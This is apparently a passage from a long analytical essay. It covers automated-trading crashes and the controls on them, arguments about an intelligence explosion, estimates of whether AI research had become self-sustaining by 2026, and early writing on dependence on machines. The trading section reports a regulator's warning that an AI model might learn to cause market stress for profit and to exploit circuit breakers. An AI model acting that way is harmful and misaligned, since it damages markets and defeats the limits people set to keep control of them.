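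Programs handle most trading in the big markets, though estimates vary. The Trade's *Beyond the Data* cites estimates linked to 2022 of 60% to 73% of American share trading, 40% to 50% of European share trading and more than 70% of futures trading. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) cites 92% for American shares in 2019. High-frequency trading is even harder to measure. According to CMS's *ESMA* (2014), the European Union's markets regulator put it at 24% or 43% of the value of shares traded in May 2013, depending on the method. These figures don't measure how many decisions people have handed over, because they also count trades where a person, such as a pension fund manager, decides to sell and a program places the orders.

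### A measured threshold

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, reported that the stock market changes abruptly to an "all-machine phase" at time scales too short for people to intervene. Few writers on the singularity have claimed to measure such a boundary between human and machine activity.

In the 2012 version of their paper, Johnson and colleagues describe searching millisecond records of share prices on several exchanges between 2006 and 2011 for sudden moves. They defined a crash as a fall of more than 0.8% in less than 1.5 seconds, with the price ticking down at least ten times before ticking up. A spike was the equivalent rise. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, a dozen or more per trading day across the market.

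Johnson and colleagues then tested whether the sizes of these events followed a power law, as large price changes over longer periods roughly do. Under a power law, doubling the size of a change makes it rarer by the same factor whatever the starting size. They repeated the test on all events lasting at least a certain time, varying that minimum. The fit was very good when the minimum was one second, but it broke down as they lowered the minimum to include shorter events. They put the change at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes.

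The figure for crashes matches the grandmaster's reaction time. Johnson and colleagues suggested that people react to falls as fast as they physically can because most traders own shares and would lose money, whereas a sudden rise gives them less reason to hurry.

To explain the change, they proposed a model with N traders, each of whom has several strategies and uses whichever has worked best recently. All of them watch the last m price moves, each recorded simply as up or down. In the model, this allows 2^(m+1) different strategies, and the behaviour of the market depends on the ratio

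η = 2^(m+1) / N.

When η is above 1, there are more strategies than traders, so few traders use the same one and their orders largely cancel out. When η is below 1, many traders unintentionally crowd into the same strategy and buy or sell together, which makes the price jump.

With 1,000 traders who watch the last 12 moves, there are 8,192 strategies, and the model's formula gives a typical price fluctuation of about 30 units. If they watch only the last three moves, there are 16 strategies and the fluctuation is at least 144 units. Johnson and colleagues identified this second case, in which many traders share few strategies, with trading on timescales below one second, because a program that must respond within milliseconds has to be simple and can use little information about the past.

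That identification is an assumption, since their data did not show who was trading. The statistical evidence also has a weakness. Events lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as events lasting 900 to 1,000 milliseconds, so raising the minimum duration quickly shrinks the sample. Almost any curve passes a test of fit more easily on a small sample. However, they reported that other statistical measures showed the same change.

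Even if the boundary is real, it separates time scales rather than dates, since every trading day contains some price moves that people can respond to and others that they can't. A singularity in these data would require the market as a whole to have become different in kind after a particular year, which a boundary at 650 milliseconds doesn't show. Johnson went well beyond his evidence when he said, in a press release that Trebuchet reprinted, that below one second "an ultrafast ecology of robots rises up to take control".

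### Trading rules as a rival explanation

Golub and colleagues found a more ordinary cause when they studied 5,140 events that met the same definition, from four very volatile months in 2008 and 2010. On average, the price moved 2.45% in about 0.4 seconds.

American shares trade on many exchanges at once. Regulators require traders to respect better prices on other exchanges, but only the best price on each one. A trader in a hurry can use an intermarket sweep order, which takes the best price on every exchange and then works through the order book of a single exchange. In the earlier example, suppose a second exchange has buyers for 100 shares at $10.00 and for 1,000 more at $9.99. The seller must take the 100 at $10.00, but can ignore the 1,000 at $9.99 and push the price on the first exchange down to $9.80.

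Sweep orders started 68% of the events. Exchanges' automatic forwarding of orders started another 5%, and Golub and colleagues could not classify the rest. In one event in October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds and then immediately recovered. The drop consisted of 58 trades, and the last 57 were marked as sweep orders.

Johnson and colleagues doubted that a faulty rule could explain the events, because spikes were about as common as crashes. That is a reason to doubt explanations based on rules that apply only to falling prices, such as restrictions on short selling, but it doesn't rule out sweep orders, which buyers can use as easily as sellers.

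Later tests also favoured ordinary causes. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found 5,529 events in large American stocks in 2007 and 2008. In about 60% of them, a single market order moved the price by at least 0.5%, and in more than 40%, a single order met the 0.8% criterion. A person could have sent such an order. Stocks with gaps in their order books were the most vulnerable. Goldman Sachs had 124 events in 2008, while the much more liquid Apple had nine. However, the data were accurate only to the second, so the researchers could not look for a change at 650 milliseconds.

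Henrichs and colleagues found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, using finer data for 100 stocks in each year. A third of the 2021 events happened on 28 January, nearly all of them in American Airlines shares. The researchers attribute that burst to a short squeeze, in which traders who have bet on a fall rush to buy shares back as the price rises. The gap between the best buying and selling prices typically widened before an event began. They conclude that the usual cause is a brief shortage of orders after traders cancel them, and that it doesn't matter whether the traders are people or programs.

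They didn't test for a boundary at 650 milliseconds either, so Johnson's observation could still be right. His explanation looks weaker. Computers probably sent most of the sweep orders and cancellations, but a thin order book can produce a sudden jump without many programs following the same strategy. The pattern stayed much the same from 2007 to 2021, while trading went from a mixture of people and machines to almost entirely machines. If the pattern depended on the balance between the two, it should have changed.

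### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The most famous failure of an automated market lasted much longer than a second. Staff of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, which Kirilenko and colleagues quote at length.

At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the company could have sold the contracts as a single block or had a person manage the sale, but it chose an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

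Volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly passed them on, often to one another, which raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep them. The higher the volume, the faster the program sold. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and fewer than 1,050 buy orders were left, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

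At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, E-mini prices stabilised and then began to recover, but many individual stocks kept falling because buyers had withdrawn. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of large American companies was down almost 1,000 points, or nearly 9%, from its opening level. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the fall, and most securities had returned to normal prices.

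The main sale ran for 13 minutes before the pause, so slow human reactions cannot explain why nobody stopped it. A person at the fund company could have switched off the program or given it a minimum price. People elsewhere also had time to act but did not know what was causing the fall.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined the records of more than 15,000 trading accounts to see whether high-frequency traders behaved differently during the crash. They classified sixteen accounts as high-frequency traders, which together had made about a third of all trades in the three days before. These traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Their pattern of trading did not change when prices fell, although they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively just before the pause. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders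 had contributed to the crash but had not caused it. The crash therefore seems to have been abrupt even though the fast programs were following their usual strategies, in a market that had run out of buyers.

Nanex, the market-data company whose definition of a sudden price move the later studies used, disputed the official account. It argued that the fund's program had sold mostly after prices hit bottom, and instead blamed delays in price data and a flood of quotes. The regulators' staff took almost five months to publish their full explanation of an event that lasted 36 minutes.

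### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost control of its trading system. Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* describes how a technician failed to copy new code to one server, which kept running an old program. The program was supposed to stop sending orders once it had filled a customer's request, but engineers had moved this function years before and never retested the program. While handling 212 small customer orders, the system sent millions of orders to the market over 45 minutes and completed more than four million trades in 154 stocks, according to the SEC. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. Advisor.ca reports that Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Again people had time to intervene, but they had not built a way to detect the fault and shut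 the system down quickly.

### Circuit breakers and price bands

A circuit breaker stops trading when prices move too far, and a price band blocks trades outside a range around the recent price. People set these limits in advance and machines enforce them, so people can control a market that moves faster than they can react.

The Chicago safeguard protects against a cascade of stop orders, which turn into sales once the price falls to a set level. Each sale pushes the price down and can set off the next. For the E-mini, the exchange paused trading if such a cascade would have moved the price by more than six index points, roughly half a per cent. During the pause, traders could send or cancel orders, but no trades could take place. An auction then set a new starting price, as it did each morning.

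During a five-second pause, a person has time to notice a crash but hardly enough to understand it. The pause worked mainly because it let orders build up again, and programs probably sent many of those orders. In that sense, the machines stabilised the market, but only because people had decided beforehand when trading should stop.

Regulators extended the idea quickly. Within two weeks of the crash, SEC chair Mary Schapiro told senators that the agency was working with exchanges on a way to pause trading in a single stock if its price moved too far. Shares in most large American companies can now trade up to 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops for five minutes. Exchanges also halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, which they did four times in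 March 2020.

These limits don't prevent some fast price moves. The average event in Golub's study moved a price by 2.45%, which would fall within a 5% band. A halt in one market also doesn't necessarily protect another, since individual stocks kept falling in 2010 after E-mini trading had paused and recovered. People can correct some damage afterwards, as they did by cancelling some of that day's trades.

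Price limits don't stop a broker's system from losing money at normal prices. In 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access, and Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case brought under it (SEC, 2013). WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* includes among its lessons that brokers need controls to halt a malfunctioning system. The rule was already in force when Knight's system failed, so control through rules also depends on whether firms follow them.

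Newer AI systems may make such limits harder to design. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and sell at the same time in a crisis. It also warned that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. The first risk resembles the crowding in Johnson's model, and circuit breakers could at least slow the resulting fall in prices. They would be less effective against a program that had learned to profit from triggering them. The committee had not seen either risk occur.

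### Speed, control and the five tests

An airbag inflates in well under a tenth of a second, faster than any driver can react. It is still under human control because engineers decided when it should fire and can change the design. When a process runs faster than people can react, they cannot steer it while it is running, but they lose control of it only when they also cannot set effective limits beforehand or stop it once they see that something is wrong.

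By this standard, people still control automated markets, though less securely than they control airbags. An engineer can test an airbag hundreds of times, but nobody designs the whole mix of programs on an exchange. Regulators have usually learned from accidents where to set the limits, and sometimes the lesson is unclear. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* cites an official report that found no clear, single cause for a sudden move in American government bonds in October 2014.

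Fast trading also does poorly on most of the five tests for a singularity. It can lower the cost of buying and selling, but nobody has traced a break in economic growth to it. Its programs are closer to Vinge's sped-up dog than to Good's ultraintelligent machine, because they are much faster than people but only at a narrow task. According to Johnson, they must be simple to be that fast.

The feedback in a crash moves prices but does not improve the trading programs. The race for speed has its own feedback, since each firm must keep up with its rivals, but investors and engineers sustain it at growing expense. Golub and colleagues mention a $300 million transatlantic cable meant to save five milliseconds. The speed of light limits such gains, so they cannot keep accelerating as those in an intelligence explosion might.

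Markets come closest to running beyond human control in how hard they are to predict. Nobody can follow thousands of interacting programs as they trade, and experts may still disagree years later about why a price collapsed. But the Flash Crash was far milder than Black Monday in October 1987, when trading was much slower and the Dow fell by more than 22% in a day.

The effects of these events were mostly reversible. Most prices recovered within the hour on 6 May 2010, and Knight's losses were permanent but did no lasting damage to the market. But giving up automated trading altogether would be much harder than pausing it.

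## Is self-sustaining AI research a sharp threshold, and has it been crossed?

Trading programs become faster only because engineers keep rebuilding them. AI research could work differently, since AI systems already do some of the work of building better ones. If they did enough of it, progress could continue without a growing supply of human effort, which is what the feedback test requires. This test is the best candidate for a sharp threshold because economists can express it as a single number with an exact cutoff.

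### From Good's argument to Chalmers's premises

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine implies only that it could design better machines than people can. His conclusion that an intelligence explosion would follow also requires the improvements to continue without shrinking too quickly. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third is 5% better than the second, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine would design a better one, but none would be more than 22% better than the first.

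The philosopher David Chalmers tried to close this gap in 2010. He used "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

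It follows from these premises that there will be AI++. Chalmers qualified each premise with "absent defeaters", which allows for a disaster or a decision to stop. He defended the second premise by arguing that whoever reaches human-level AI will probably have used a method they can extend, as engineers extend most technologies.

The third premise serves the same purpose as Good's last step. Chalmers based it on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. This rules out shrinking gains. If each system is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, the 73rd new system is about a thousand times as intelligent as the original.

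But the thesis leaves open how long each design takes. If the first took a month and each later one took 20% longer than the one before, the 73rd would be finished after about 250,000 years. The word "soon" in the third premise therefore needs a separate argument.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, separates the hypothesis into a quantity, a claim about its growth, and a discontinuity. The quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, and its growth must be accelerating and sustained. Intelligence growing exponentially at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, so most defenders assume hyperbolic growth. In Bostrom's model, for example, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. The discontinuity comes when machines are so far ahead of humans that human fate depends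 mainly on how people interact with them.

For the sake of argument, Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence. He attacks the assumptions about growth, which he considers extraordinary enough to need extraordinary evidence, and he gives four further reasons to doubt them:

- Good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
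- A single slow step can hold back the whole process, however much the other steps speed up.
- Growth runs into physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponentially more computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

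Thorstad also rejects Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had compared Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. A small difference in ability seemed to have produced a large difference in results. Thorstad replies that one example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that the proportion would hold through many generations of machines. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but much worse at designing computers.

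This leaves Chalmers's third premise unsupported, though not refuted. Thorstad's objection from diminishing returns is less decisive than it looks because, as he acknowledges, many defenders of an intelligence explosion accept that ideas get harder to find and include this in their models. For them, the question is how fast that happens.

Thorstad's own example of Moore's law shows why that matters. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times. Research effort rose 18-fold, or only about four doublings, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of transistors. If chips had been doing the research, and twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research, progress would have accelerated despite the diminishing returns.

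Thorstad's point about computing power applies here, since more transistors don't automatically mean more research. But whether gains look linear depends on the scale used to measure them. A 400-point lead in chess ratings means odds of about ten to one at any level, so a steady rise in rating means exponentially better odds against a fixed opponent. The feedback loop depends on how much more research a better system gets done, not on any particular scale of intelligence.

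### The line at r = 1

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, puts the question in a form that has an exact answer. It assumes that AI systems do all the research on AI software while the stock of computers stays fixed. Let r be the number of times AI capability doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Capability doubles when an improvement lets the systems do twice as much research.

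Forethought illustrates this with AI systems that each write one research paper a month. At first there is one system, and doubling its efficiency takes two papers, or two months. The same computers can then run two systems. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in 1.5 months and progress speeds up, but if it takes six, they need three months and progress slows down. The cutoff is four papers, twice the original number.

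In general, one doubling of capability multiplies cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. The workforce has meanwhile doubled. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the last. The table applies this formula to a first doubling of 12 months.

| r | First four doublings (months) | Tenth doubling (months) | Time for ten doublings (months) |
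|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 4.2 | 75 |
| 1.0 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 120 |
| 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17.0, 20.2 | 57 | 295 |

Ten doublings make the systems about a thousand times as capable. When r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.891 times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, an infinite number of doublings would take 12/(1 − 0.891), or about 110 months. This is a finite-time singularity, like the one in the population equation of 1960. When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is 0.8, capability keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

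Progress can therefore accelerate even while ideas get harder to find, as Thorstad says they do, provided each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last. This model has a sharp threshold at r = 1.

As with the population equation, though, being just over the threshold makes little difference for a long time. Ten doublings take 116 months with r at 1.01 and 124 months with r at 0.99. Only the first case ever reaches infinity, and that takes about 146 years.

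The starting speed can matter more than whether r is above or below 1. Forethought considers a case where automated research begins with a doubling time of one month and r is only 0.7. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress is slowing, but capability still grows about 30-fold in a bit under a year. The process in the table with r = 1.2 takes four years to make the same gain. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore treats the initial speed-up separately from r.

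### What blurs the line

The definition of r assumes that AI does all the research, which is not yet true anywhere. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, handle the more general case by measuring the strength of the whole loop. If AI systems that are 1% more capable raise total research effort by s%, the loop sustains its own acceleration when r × s is greater than 1. If r is 2, this happens once s passes 0.5, while people are still doing much of the work. If r is 0.9 and s is no higher than 1, it never happens, even if AI replaces every human researcher.

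Full automation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for crossing the threshold. This is easy to miss because people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things. According to a note for METR (2026), some apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only to growth that is faster than exponential or fully autonomous. By the loosest definition, recursive self-improvement began years ago.

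The need for computing power makes the threshold even less clear. A million AI researchers might achieve little without computers to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill (2025) show in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that if extra thinking can partly make up for a lack of experiments, a fixed supply of computing power weakens the loop. If it can't, research eventually grows only as fast as computing power, and the explosion fails whatever the value of r.

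More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and AI researchers could also work around the shortage by planning experiments more carefully or learning from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that had used less than a thousandth as much computing power. But small experiments may be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that new algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, better algorithms would stop helping until someone built a bigger computer.

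Experiments also take time. Training a leading model can occupy a data centre for months, and some discoveries have to happen in sequence. Ho and Whitfill point out that the usual equations ignore these delays and so absurdly imply that suddenly adding many AI researchers would produce almost infinite progress at once. Forethought replies that companies could use some of their gains to shorten training. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a two-month run could take a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective computing power. Training time would then delay an explosion without preventing it, but only if each run could be shorter than the last.

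The value of r also changes. It must eventually fall to zero, because a fixed stock of computers has limited capacity. It could fall much earlier, because AI speeds up some parts of the research more than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which the loop accelerates for a while and then stalls because AI can't improve the other part.

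A spurt might also affect only certain skills. AI systems could get rapidly better at tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimising code, while improving less at medicine or management. The loop would be self-sustaining inside AI companies, but most people would see little change.

However, the loop could accelerate even if software research alone is too weak to drive it. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more computers, which help to produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues add this channel to the others, and the total may exceed the threshold even if no single channel does. Like the loop Clark described in his lecture, this one depends on customers, investors and chip factories, so it is slower and easier to interrupt than a loop of software research alone. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months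 of 2026.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast the effort behind it grew. Forethought reports these central estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Solving logical constraint problems | 3.5 |
| Learning to play from less data | 1.6 |
| Recognising images | 1.4 |
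| Linear programming, a method of planning | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Most estimates are above 1, but the range for image recognition runs from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought raises its best guess for AI to roughly 1 to 4 because these figures mostly measure efficiency and leave out new abilities and improvements made after training. It then lowers the range to 0.5 to 2 because past progress happened while computing power was growing quickly. Both adjustments rest largely on judgement.

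That final range covers very different futures. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 24 and 48 months when r is 0.5. When r is 2, they take 8.5 and 6 months, and growth reaches infinity about 41 months from the start.

Ho and Whitfill are more doubtful. When they measured research effort by the number of published papers, their central estimates of r were above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and language models, but with wide uncertainty. They then measured effort using OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort, r is about 0.96.

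A more important correction applies if AI multiplies the supply of researchers but not the computing power for experiments, because then only the third of research effort that comes from researchers grows. Under the simplest assumption about how researchers and computing power combine, this divides every estimate by three and brings all of Ho and Whitfill's below 1.

Neither result is secure. OpenAI also builds on academic research, where effort has probably grown more slowly. Counting that work would lower the estimated growth in effort and raise r. The estimates above 1 are not fully independent, since *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* and the earlier Forethought report both draw heavily on the same 2024 study. All of these estimates assume that AI researchers will add to progress as human researchers have. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate needs experiments,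 such as giving researchers random amounts of computing power and measuring how much they discover.

### How much AI research does AI do?

In November, Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reported experts' forecast that superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, with AI speeding up research in a possible runaway loop. The best measurements come from the months before this forecast, and most are AI companies' measurements of themselves.

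In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share, as rated by Anthropic's own models, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

These findings are compatible. By Amdahl's law, even if AI did 26% of the work instantly, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The index also gives little direct evidence about r, because a system can lead many projects without making the next system much better at leading them.

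OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The company based the claim on its own measurements and said that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. The system's help is useful, but it can't expand without limit while it needs so much human attention.

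Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces another OpenAI figure, in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. He guesses that the steepest rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows that researchers use the agents heavily, but it doesn't measure how much faster the researchers make discoveries.

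The technology writer Ramez Naam looked for such an effect in September and found that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat. In a paper published the same month, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers wrote that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame. Naam's finding doesn't rule this out, but the extrapolations assume that AI will succeed at longer, less clearly defined projects as it has at shorter ones.

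Earlier company figures look more dramatic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that lines of code merged per engineer per day had risen about eightfold since 2024. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude's share of the company's code was under 5% before the company first released its programming tool, Claude Code. But lines of code are a poor measure of research, because AI makes code easier to produce and engineers may write more of it for less important purposes.

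Anthropic also compared its researchers' decisions during projects with those of its models. By Anthropic's own assessment, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This comparison is more relevant because choosing what to try next is one of the skills that critics say AI lacks. It still doesn't show that the model could run a whole research programme, where early mistakes affect everything that follows.

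METR tested AI models' research ability more directly, using a contest in which programmers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Successive improvements, 82 in all, had made the training 33 times as fast, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. METR estimated that each further gain of 1% took about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500, and that most of this time went into ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and their contributions were small.

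One explanation is that the agents had little easy work left. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches quickly picks the fruit there and is then little help. An agent with a similar limit could bring a large one-off gain without making AI research self-sustaining. Research would sustain itself only if each improvement also let the next agent do harder work.

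### Measuring the strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether current AI systems meet this condition. They divided the loop into three parts:

- Research effort improves algorithms. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this return at 1.
- Better algorithms raise AI capability. Each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.
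- More capable AI adds to research effort. This is the least certain part.

AI research is self-sustaining only if the product of the three factors exceeds 1. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15% to reach that threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the loop would be at the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

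The actual effect has probably been smaller. As of early 2025, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. Claude gained 16 points between then and Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's engineers recently estimated that it made them about four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, compounded, which gives the loop a strength of a little under 0.6. For the strength to reach 1, Claude would have had to make the engineers about 12 times as productive.

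Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, which also relied on self-reports, technical workers put their gains at 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would imply only about 4% per point. Faster engineering also doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because research requires more than people's work.

But an average over 16 points could hide a recent crossing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the same method would give about 17% per point, just over the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The METR note calls the calibration "very loose" and cannot exclude an extended and rapid acceleration.

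There is therefore moderately strong evidence that AI research was not yet sustaining its own acceleration in autumn 2026. The direct signs of faster progress are weak, and the calculated effect falls short of the threshold even with a generous figure for productivity. But AI's share of the work is growing quickly, and the companies with the best data publish only some of it.

### Could anyone see the crossing?

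To observe the threshold directly, a company would have to keep its staff and computers fixed and see whether each doubling of capability still took less time than the last. But leading AI companies have been increasing their staff two- to threefold a year, and the computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year. If progress speeds up under these conditions, it is hard to tell how much is due to AI and how much to the added staff and computing power.

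Even a company that held its resources fixed would have trouble detecting the acceleration. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the third is only 2.5 months shorter than the first. Epoch estimates that language-model training efficiency has doubled every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Measurement error could easily hide an acceleration of that size for years.

The line is therefore sharp in theory but not in practice. A loop with constant strength either accelerates or doesn't, and the two cases eventually differ in kind. In a real company, the loop's strength depends on which parts of research AI can do, how many computers are available and which discoveries remain. It can rise above 1 during a series of easy improvements and fall back when the next step requires a larger training run. A brief crossing would change the speed of research for a time, and historians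 might later find it in the company's records. A crossing would be the threshold Good had in mind only if the loop's strength stayed above 1 through many generations of machines.

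## What is dependence on technology, and how can it be measured?

The threshold at r = 1 concerns how fast machines improve, not how much people rely on them. In the rival account, dependence on technology has been rising for centuries, and the events of 2026 continue that rise. Writers have explored this idea since the age of steam, at first mostly in satire and fiction.

### Butler and the loss of steam

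The English writer Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines* as a letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. He suggested that machines evolve as species do, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection, and that they would one day be the superior race. For the time being, he wrote, people depended on machines for "innumerable benefits", and machines depended on people to feed, repair and reproduce them.

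If people can't give up a technology, that shows only that they need it, as they need rain. Servitude to machines would also require the machines, or their owners, to direct what people do. Butler inferred servitude from need alone. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that any objection that this was impossible would prove that human servitude had already begun.

In a later preface to *Erewhon*, Butler recalled that this letter was the first part of the novel he wrote. *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that has destroyed its modern machinery, and it includes extracts from *The Machines*, the treatise that persuaded people to do so. *The Machines* imagines that every tool, every scrap of clothing and all knowledge of mechanics vanish at once, and predicts that the human race would die out within six weeks. Much the same would have happened to Stone Age hunters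 in a cold climate, so this thought experiment cannot be used to date the start of dependence.

In the concluding chapter of *The Machines*, Butler then imagines people losing steam power alone. This would not return them to life before steam, because their numbers had grown because of it. It would be as though the population had suddenly doubled with no extra food. His most useful point is that the harm of losing a technology can be far greater than the benefit it brought when it arrived, since people have arranged their lives around it.

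An opponent in the novel replies that machines are only extra limbs, and that a man with a spade has lengthened his forearm. People depend completely on their own legs without thinking of it as bondage. The opponent describes a railway as a foot that five hundred people may own at once, but the reply works less well there than it does for spades, because a passenger cannot steer a train the way he steers his foot.

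In Butler's account, the Erewhonians sided with the treatise and destroyed all machinery that had been in use for less than 271 years, a figure they reached after a series of compromises. Compromise was probably the only way to choose a figure, since the treatise warned that bondage would arrive "by imperceptible approaches".

### Forster and the loss of alternatives

In E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, people live alone in underground cells, and a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food and conversation. The story shows several ways dependence can deepen while the service stays the same.

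The authorities abolish respirators, the only equipment that lets people visit the surface. Hardly anyone objects, because hardly anyone wants to go. Life in the cells is no different the next day, but people have lost their alternative to it. They also gradually lose their knowledge of the Machine. Each worker understands his own part better and his neighbour's part less, until nobody alive understands the whole.

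People complain about faults at first and then get used to them, even stinking bathwater and a sighing noise in the music. Complaints are therefore a poor measure of how well a system is working. The first fault they cannot get used to is the failure of their beds, and by then the Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else, needs repair itself. Eventually the communication system fails and the underground civilisation dies with it.

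Any claim about dependence on technology has to specify who or what depends on it. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops," a few people survive on the surface, where the Machine's inhabitants believed nobody could live. The human species could therefore continue without the Machine, although the inhabitants' way of life could not.

### Ellul, Winner and reverse adaptation

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul used "technique" to mean all the rationally developed methods that are the most efficient available in every field of activity, as P2P Foundation's *Technological Society* quotes him. This definition covers filing systems and advertising campaigns as well as engines. Ellul thought the goals these methods once served, such as happiness or justice, had become empty phrases that no longer influence what people do.

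The American political theorist Langdon Winner developed these ideas in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He began by distinguishing dependence from the interdependence that people often attribute to modern technology, in which everyone relies on everyone else. A household depends on its electricity company far more than the company depends on that household, because cutting off one customer barely affects the company. Dependence therefore gives power to whoever runs the parts of a system that everything else in it needs.

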